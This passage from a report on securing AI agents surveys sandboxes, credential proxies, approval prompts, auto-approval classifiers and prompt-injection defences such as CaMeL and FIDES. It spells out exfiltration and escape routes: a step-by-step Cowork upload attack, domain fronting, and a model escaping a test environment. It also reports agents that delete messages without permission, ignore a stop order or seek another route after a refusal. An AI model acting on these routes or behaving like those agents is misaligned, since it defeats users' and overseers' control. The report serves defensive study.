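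Step 6 blocks some forms of the DNS trick that worked on Java applets in 1996. Earlier versions of Claude Code connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to. The current check still allows names that resolve to addresses on a company's private network, so that agents can use internal sites. An attacker who controlled the DNS entry for a permitted site could probably still reach machines on that network.

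The proxy also relies on the site name a program gives it, because by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. A program can therefore sometimes name a permitted site but reach another on the same hosting provider, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic says in its documentation that the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary.

Several defaults matter more than these technical gaps. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. So do local connectors, the programs that link an agent to services such as a mailbox. Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole disk, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access. By default, the host boundary protects most files from being changed but not from being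 read, so their secrecy depends on the network boundary.

Codex has similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default mode on a user's computer keeps the network off until the user enables it. The user can then add OpenAI's proxy, which applies rules about destinations to the agent's commands and any programs they start. The agent normally asks permission to go beyond the sandbox, but OpenAI also offers a setting that removes both the sandbox and these requests. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

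### Keeping credentials outside

Many tasks require an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use an account. A hijacked agent that can read the token can send it to an attacker, who can then use the account from anywhere until the token expires. Jansen and Karygiannis addressed this problem in 1999 by leaving a mobile agent's signing key with a second agent on the home platform. Designers now often keep the token in a proxy outside the sandbox.

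In Claude Code, a user can "mask" a token so that commands in the sandbox get a placeholder instead. A command includes the placeholder in its request to a site such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The proxy replaces it with the real token only if the user has approved that token for that site. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this, and the setting that allows decryption is still experimental. Masking a file that contains a token works on Linux, but on a Mac Claude Code blocks the file, so programs that need it fail.

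The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers also checks what the agent does with its access. Inside the sandbox, Git has a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks details such as whether the upload is going to the agent's assigned branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

Unless the proxy checks each operation, a hijacked agent can still use a token that it cannot see. If the token permits the agent to delete a project, the proxy will attach it to a deletion request as it would to any other request. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents their theft, but limiting the damage also requires either these checks or a token with few permissions.

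### Virtual machines and Kubernetes

A local sandbox like Anthropic's shares the laptop's kernel. E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services for running agents' code, use Firecracker microVMs on their own servers, each with its own kernel. For someone with private files on a laptop, running the agent remotely may matter more than the separate kernel. The laptop's disk is not attached to the remote machine, so a mistake in a file rule cannot expose it. But the user has to copy the project folder to the server and the results back, and give the agent access to the mailbox if the task requires it.

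A microVM does not restrict which sites the agent may contact. For agents that run on servers, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running them in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, and allowing outgoing connections only to approved addresses. It also recommends separate environments for users or jobs that must not share data.

Anthropic runs a virtual machine on the user's computer for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it did not expect most of Cowork's users to be able to judge a shell command. The virtual machine can access only the folders made available to it, such as the one the user selects. Access to a folder can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. An agent that cannot delete a file may still be able to replace its contents.

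At first the whole agent ran inside this virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out, so that the virtual machine ran only the code that the agent executes. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts that code. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some of them must communicate with programs on the host. Companies also objected that their security software could not monitor what happened inside the virtual machine.

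Organisations that run many agents may use Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines. In 2025 its developers began the Agent Sandbox project, which gives each agent a long-lived container with its own storage and network identity. An operator can run that container under gVisor or in a lightweight virtual machine, and can start some containers in advance so that agents don't have to wait.

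The operator still has to set the network rules. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial on a Google developer forum, uses Google's version of Agent Sandbox to run code that an agent has proposed. Its test program checks whether it is running under gVisor, then tries to reach the public internet and the server that supplies the machine's cloud credentials. The internet connection should succeed and the request for credentials should fail. With those settings, the sandbox protects the machine and its credentials, but code that had access to a user's mail could send that mail to any website.

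### Harm through permitted folders and services

Suppose the example agent runs its commands in Claude Code's sandbox and reads the mailbox through a connector. The user has allowed access to the supplier's website, and the instruction hidden on that site is now to delete the user's photographs as well as send the mail to an attacker.

The operating system blocks the command to delete the photographs because they are outside the project folder. The proxy blocks any command that tries to send mail to the attacker's server, unless the user approves the unfamiliar address. But the agent's tool for fetching web pages does not use this proxy. If the tool's permission rules allow the attacker's site, the agent can still leak the mail by putting it in a web address. The user can close this gap by running all of Claude Code, including its tools and connectors, in one container or virtual machine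 with a restricted network.

Permitted services remain a way out, even for an agent in a virtual machine. Outside researchers showed this with Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's own servers in order to work:

1. The attacker places a file in the user's folder. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The agent reads the file and follows the instructions, which tell it to read other files in the folder.
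3. It uploads those files to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees that the destination is Anthropic, which is on the allowlist, and lets the upload through. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine and the proxy both worked as designed. Anthropic added a second proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic's servers without the session's own token. This works for one service whose maker also controls the sandbox. A user who permits a file-sharing site would need some other way to tell their own account from an attacker's.

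Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as permission to use every function the site offers. A user may add a code-sharing site so that the agent can download a program, but the agent may also be able to publish text there. GitLab, another site for storing and developing software, offers customers an optional list of more than a hundred recommended domains for their agents. The list includes Amazon's file storage, where anyone, including an attacker, can rent space. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that agents could use it to leak data.

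The agent can also do harm within the service itself. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* gives the examples of deleting proposed changes to a program and posting floods of comments. These actions need no connection to an attacker, so blocking unfamiliar sites does not prevent them.

A service that a sandbox permits may have connections that the sandbox lacks. For example, many companies let sandboxed programs download software packages through an internal proxy that can reach the internet. If the proxy has a flaw, an agent may be able to exploit it to reach anything the proxy can. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports GitLab's analysis of a case in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment this way. GitLab advises permitting few services, issuing short-lived credentials for one task at a time, and having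 sensitive services check every request, even those from inside the company.

The sandbox also cannot detect a bad edit in the folder where the agent is supposed to work. The example agent could change the supplier's bank details in the user's document, either by mistake or because it followed instructions on the web page. The operating system would allow the change because the agent needs to write to that document to do its job. A backup would help only if the user noticed the change. Giving the agent read-only access to the original and a separate folder for its results would at least leave a correct version for comparison.

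An agent's edit can also take effect outside the sandbox. If the agent adds a line to a project script that the user later runs, that line will run with the user's full permissions. InfoQ notes that several attacks on coding agents worked this way, with a trusted program outside the sandbox using a file that the agent had altered inside it. Claude Code's list of protected files covers common cases but cannot include every script a user might run.

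### When the sandbox does not start

Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default, meaning that the agent keeps working when the sandbox is unavailable. If bubblewrap is missing on a Linux machine, for example, the agent runs its commands without a sandbox. Users can make the sandbox fail closed by setting Claude Code to exit instead.

GitLab uses Anthropic's sandbox-runtime to isolate flows, the automated agent tasks it runs on build machines. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow runs without the sandbox if the runtime is not installed or lacks the operating system privileges it needs. The agent can then contact any site that the build machine can reach, and GitLab prints a warning in the job's log.

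Failing open is practical because everyone can keep working when a program or privilege is missing. An administrator who prefers the stricter rule can make jobs stop when the sandbox is unavailable. Even this does not guarantee isolation, because the rule relies on a command named srt being present, and a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls what that command does.

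The setup script is also a risk. According to GitLab's security guidance, it runs outside the sandbox with an access token belonging to whoever started the flow. A colleague who can edit the project's configuration can therefore influence what runs under that person's authority. GitLab also advises customers to restrict the build machine's outgoing traffic, for example with a firewall, because this protection works even if the sandbox does not start.

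Developers can also weaken a sandbox because its strict rules get in the agent's way. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposes letting agents write to `/tmp`, the machine's general folder for temporary files, where language models habitually put their working notes. Agents that could not write there resorted to awkward workarounds, such as copying other projects into their working folder. According to the proposal, the change posed no meaningful security risk, and GitLab's documentation now lists the folder as writable.

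### Who uses sandboxes

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38 per cent) ran their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never done so. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course, and he calls the results anecdotal. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A third of the respondents who used agents worked in security, so he expects the share of all users who sandbox their agents to be considerably lower.

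The survey's wording, however, may understate sandbox use. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their agent was sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share to 49 per cent, but some may have been wrong about their protection. Most respondents used Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox is off by default.

Most of the 35 people without a sandbox (21) had never considered using one. Eleven knew of no good options, nine thought the benefit did not justify the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult.

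Of the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set up their tools and logins again inside the sandbox, and eight about getting network connections to work. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, while six of the seven former users said the benefit was not worth the effort.

Prasakis designed SideKernel to address these complaints and compared it with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of the 23 features he tested for, and the other three had 12 each. He was the only tester of his own product, and the scores measure whether features exist, not how easy they are to use.

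Some of SideKernel's conveniences weaken its boundaries. It automatically gives the agent access to the user's current folder, so the agent can read or destroy anything there. When the agent starts a server inside the microVM, such as a test version of a website, SideKernel makes it available on the user's Mac without asking. This spares the user the network configuration that respondents disliked, but Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this feature to expose a harmful service to the host.

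## Approval prompts and data-sharing notices in agents since 2023

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but someone still has to decide when the agent may exceed those limits or send data out. Agent makers have mostly left these decisions to users. Users learn from a disclosure that their data will go to another company, while a link warning applies to a single transmission and an approval prompt to a single action.

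### What users need to know before they answer

Apple connected its assistant Siri to OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2024 and had Siri ask users before passing on a request. Users could turn this prompt off for ordinary requests, but Siri still asked before sending a file. Users need to know who will receive their data and what the recipient may do with it to answer such a prompt sensibly. What OpenAI could do with data from Siri depended on whether the user had signed in to a ChatGPT account, which was a setting separate from the prompt. Apple said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who used ChatGPT without an account, but if users had signed in, the terms of their ChatGPT account applied.

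In November 2025 Apple tightened its App Store rules for other companies' apps, which must disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. Developers can choose the wording. One permission may cover months of use, including messages written after the user agreed to share data.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a check on the web addresses that its agents open, since an address can contain text from the user's conversation. OpenAI keeps an index of public addresses, compiled without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may open it without asking, because nobody can have composed it from this user's data. Otherwise the agent must try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

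The user then has to work out what the address contains and whether the task requires sending it, which is hard because an encoded line of private mail can look like an order number. The check also leaves a covert channel. An attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet and, if the index included them, have the agent reveal a password by opening the pages that spell it.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser. It asked for approval before making purchases, and users had to watch while it did certain sensitive tasks, such as sending email. Anthropic's browser agent, introduced that August, asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. To respond to an approval prompt, the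 user needs to know what the action will change, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it is part of the task.

Many approval prompts do not give users enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

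An approval prompt also has to come from software that can stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent in plain language to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her, and did not stop when she told it to.

### How often users approve

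In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent that August. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. People may find a plan easier to judge than a command, but they may also reject a plan because they want a different one.

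Most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

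Some users stop reading approval prompts carefully because they are tired or in a hurry. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, much as people do with browser warnings. The study therefore cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

Sandboxing reduces prompts because an agent can act freely within fixed limits. Anthropic reported 84 per cent fewer prompts in its own use of Claude Code, though this figure does not measure harmful actions. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the general direction of the work instead of checking each step, which requires them to notice when it goes wrong.

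### What people notice when they supervise an agent

In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

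The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, like the role players in the bank study. The rate may well be higher among programmers protecting their own files. Anthropic also used the results to promote a product that replaces manual approval. Even so, the fall during longer sessions fits what practitioners say about fatigue.

Yan obtained better results from 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. Another group used a model that approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. Participants in this group blocked only 53.9 per cent of the overreach.

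Overreach can be harmless, and participants' approval varied with the action. When they decided on every action, 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. About a third let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet or read private messages. These prompts described each action in plain language, unlike many prompts in coding agents. The whole study took a mean of about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about attention over weeks.

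People seem to notice visible failures much more easily than silent ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. This is worrying for security because leaks usually leave no sign.

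Showing people more of the agent's work has had mixed results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface for finding errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined websites that steer visitors into choices they did not intend. Human supervision helped agents avoid these tricks, but supervisors focused on the agent's path and gave less attention to the rest of the screen, and supervising took more mental effort.

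### A year of approval prompts

Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 200 times a day, every day of the year, and one action in 2,000 is harmful. The user approves 93 per cent of requests regardless of their content. The number of harmful actions that pass in a year is

200 × 365 × (1/2,000) × 0.93 ≈ 34.

By luck, the user also stops two or three harmful actions, along with about 5,100 harmless ones.

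Now suppose the agent asks only before actions that are irreversible or send something out, and that these make up 10 of the 200 daily actions but include 80 per cent of the harmful ones, or 29 a year. The other seven harmful actions run without a prompt, but the user can undo them. A user who still approves 93 per cent of prompts without reading them lets 27 of the 29 through. With the seven reversible ones, the total is again about 34, so asking less often saves time but does not reduce the number of harmful actions that run.

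The benefit depends on what the user does with that time. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, 200 prompts take 26 minutes a day and ten take 80 seconds. If the user spends a minute on each of the ten and catches half the harmful actions, about 15 irreversible or outward-going harmful actions get through in a year instead of 27. The user also has more reason to read each prompt, because one in 125 now concerns a harmful action instead of one in 2,000.

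These proportions are invented, and real agents may not know which actions are irreversible. For example, a file edit is easy to undo if a backup exists but may be impossible to undo otherwise.

### Who is responsible after a click

Supporters of approval prompts argue that they keep a person in charge. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* describes oversight as one of the main ways to keep an agent's actions consistent with what its user intended. Users also have information that the software lacks, such as whether they still need an old timesheet. Yan's results give this view some support, because all seven cases of overreach would have gone ahead if nobody had asked for approval.

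Critics reply that a prompt can shift blame to users who do not understand what they are approving. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises everything in the script, even though the prompt does not show the script's contents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, adds that relying on users in this way makes them more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

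Such a prompt may not protect the designer in court either. Heckman and Wobbrock wrote in 1999 that most American states would relieve a designer of liability for negligence if the user had recognised, understood and voluntarily accepted the danger. A click, however, is weak evidence that the user understood it. Heckman and Wobbrock expected the law to hold the designer responsible to the extent that users could not understand what an agent could do and how it would make decisions. They argued from general principles because courts had decided almost nothing about agents.

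One remedy is to make prompts more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in them whether the user can recover from an action. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that users oversee changes to the terms of the task instead of approving each action, and that they get screenshots or short video replays to check the result. This proposal fits the higher rejection rate for plans. However, a hijacked agent can still depart from an agreed plan, so other software must compare the agent's actions with it.

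A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach, less than participants who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Users had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, but still reported feeling highly in control.

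Yan compared whole designs, so the study cannot show why people who wrote rules approved more. The result counts against the idea that users will protect themselves if they can write the policy. A rule of "never" would have worked, but few people wanted to commit to one before seeing a specific case.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents try to find another way to complete a task after a user refuses a request. An agent that is refused one command may therefore try a different one with the same effect. Agents can also exceed what the user wanted while staying within their permissions.

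### Letting a classifier decide when to ask

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to have a second model review actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one such system in March, and in August the company began making it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

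1. Reading a file goes ahead without review, as does editing one inside the project folder.
2. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a fast filter decides only whether to flag the action. Anthropic tuned it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

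The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decisions, and instructions hidden on a page do not reach it directly. However, the classifier may be unable to determine where a detail came from, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

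Asking the classifier to reconsider reduced its false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent in a sample of 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. But the share of real overeager actions it missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. When the classifier missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

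*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Auto-review, which reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

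The published tests of dangerous actions give these error rates:

| Source | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
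| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The rates are not comparable across products because each test used different cases. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Apollo's 7 per cent, down from 12, includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while improving the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

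If Anthropic's rates of 17 and 0.4 per cent held for the user with 200 prompts a day, about six harmful actions would get through in a year instead of 34. The classifier would also block about 290 harmless actions, so only one block in 11 would be correct. Browser warnings have the same base-rate problem, but here the agent handles most false alarms by trying another route, without interrupting the user.

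Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent of attacks had succeeded against the company's latest models without these safeguards, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

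*How Agents Ask for Permission* argues that users may have little or no control over an automatic reviewer. Claude Code lets users and organisations add rules, including absolute prohibitions, but its classifier does not check edits inside the project folder, including changes to scripts that the user later runs. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. A model that hid its intentions might also make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

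Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations should have a second person review consequential actions. This would help only if both people paid attention. If each reviewer missed dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about three-quarters of those commands would get past both, even with independent mistakes.

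## Controlling what an agent does with data it may use

The example agent may both read the mailbox and fetch web pages. A sandbox checks each access separately, so it does not stop the agent from putting private mail in a web address. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar gap for credentials, which let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. To stop the leak, software has to track where the agent's data came from and decide where that data may go.

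### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users never to combine all three. This advice is hard to follow because an agent that reads and answers email has all of them: the mailbox holds private data, anyone can send its owner a message, and a reply can carry data out.

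Willison listed 17 cases that researchers had reported by June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who connect tools from different makers don't get this protection, because no single company controls the combination. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 differently worded messages would have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting through at least once.

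Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this condition into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes photographs or alters a supplier's bank details. If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the designer must provide another reliable check.

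Meta lets an agent exchange one property for another during a session if it cannot switch back. The example agent could fetch the supplier's pages first, without access to the mailbox, then lose its network connection and open the mail. It would still have read the hidden instruction but would have no way to send the mail out. It would have to show its comparison to the user instead of saving it in the project folder, because writing a file changes something. It also couldn't open a link in a message.

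An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads untrusted pages and communicates freely could post spam, and Meta says the rule does not address this. Meta also concedes that a user may approve an action without checking it.

### Choosing the actions before reading the data

Under the Rule of Two, one untrusted page limits what the agent may do for the rest of the session. A less restrictive approach lets the agent read the page but stops the text from influencing which actions it takes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build such agents. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so each pattern rules out some tasks.

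In the strictest pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In a looser pattern, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send the schedule to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another recipient, but it can change what the message says.

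Another pattern gives each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer. For example, an agent collecting invoices for the accounts department asks one model per file whether the file is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can then do little more than cause that file to be included. A further pattern protects against the user. It deletes a customer's prompt before a sales chatbot writes its reply, so the customer cannot use the prompt to persuade the chatbot to give a discount.

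In 2023, Willison proposed a more flexible design that uses two language models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can then tell the software to put `$VAR` in an email without seeing the answer itself. In the last pattern, code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls both the tools and the quarantined model.

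Fixing an agent's actions in advance does not control what data they contain. Suppose an assistant drafts a reply to an attacker's email. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant look up private information and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. The user asked for a reply, so the agent has followed its plan, and even a careful user might approve the message. To prevent this, the designer needs a rule about which data may go to whom.

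### One request under CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such rules to the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose the user of the example agent asks it to compare the supplier's emailed offers with a list of requirements in the project folder and the prices on the supplier's website. The program might look like this:

```
offers = mail.search(sender="sales@supplier.example")
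needs  = files.read("requirements.txt")
prices = web.fetch("supplier.example/prices")
answer = LLM("Compare the offers with our needs", offers, needs, prices)
files.write("comparison.txt", answer)
```

1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, writes the program. It has read no mail and no web pages, so the hidden instruction cannot influence it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores each result under a name and does not show the contents to the planner.
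3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Here `offers` came from an outside sender and only the user may read it, while `prices` came from the web and anyone may read it.
4. The fourth line passes the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model reads the hidden instruction and may try to obey it, but it can only return text. Its answer inherits the restrictions on everything it read, so only the user may read `answer`.
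5. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. This one allows the program to fetch an address that the user supplied and to save private data in the user's own folder. It would not allow the program to send `answer` to a web server.

Suppose the user asks the agent to open a link in the supplier's latest message. The second model extracts the link from the mail, so the address carries the mail's label, and the interpreter blocks the request or asks the user. The interpreter cannot distinguish the supplier's real link from an address that the second model has filled with private text. Lampson's masking rule would also forbid an address chosen after reading the mail, but CaMeL can at least let the user decide.

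The planner also has to write code for results it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks did not specify the format of the results. An ordinary agent can work out the format when a result arrives, but for CaMeL the researchers had to add it to every description. They consider this a small task that designers need to do only once per set of tools.

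*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports results for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks and prompt injections. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let four attacks through. The SecureClaw team ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

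Separating the two models does not provide this protection without the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL when its policy checks were off and it used a model called MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent again completed far fewer tasks. In one task, the agent was told to follow the instructions in a file exactly, and the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. The untrusted text therefore determined the agent's actions, and only a policy check could have stopped them.

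### FIDES and the agent's usual loop

An ordinary agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps this loop and adds labels to it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of Willison's two-model design.

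In FIDES, a label records whether a value is trusted and who may read it. A value made from *x* and *y* is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an email, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read a document, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. It allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and it allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The second rule limits where the data can go, but it does not stop a prompt injection from taking control of the agent.

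If the model read an untrusted email directly, the first rule would block most of its later actions. FIDES therefore puts such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. When the next step depends on the text, the model can query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted. For a request such as "if any of these emails proposes a meeting, put it in my calendar", the first answer is limited to yes or no. An attacker can influence that answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. If the answer is yes, the agent has a quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable and passes that to the calendar.

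Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They did not use the restricted answers, which they thought most of the tasks did not need. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed in four simulated settings, averaged over five runs, and the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
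|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack in both designs. They also cut the ordinary agent's completed tasks from 84 to 42 per cent, averaged over the four settings. Hiding untrusted text in variables raised this to 50 per cent. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, this method's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the variables better.

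The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but designers of real agents do not know in advance where attackers will put their text. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often designers would label data correctly.

### What the labels guarantee

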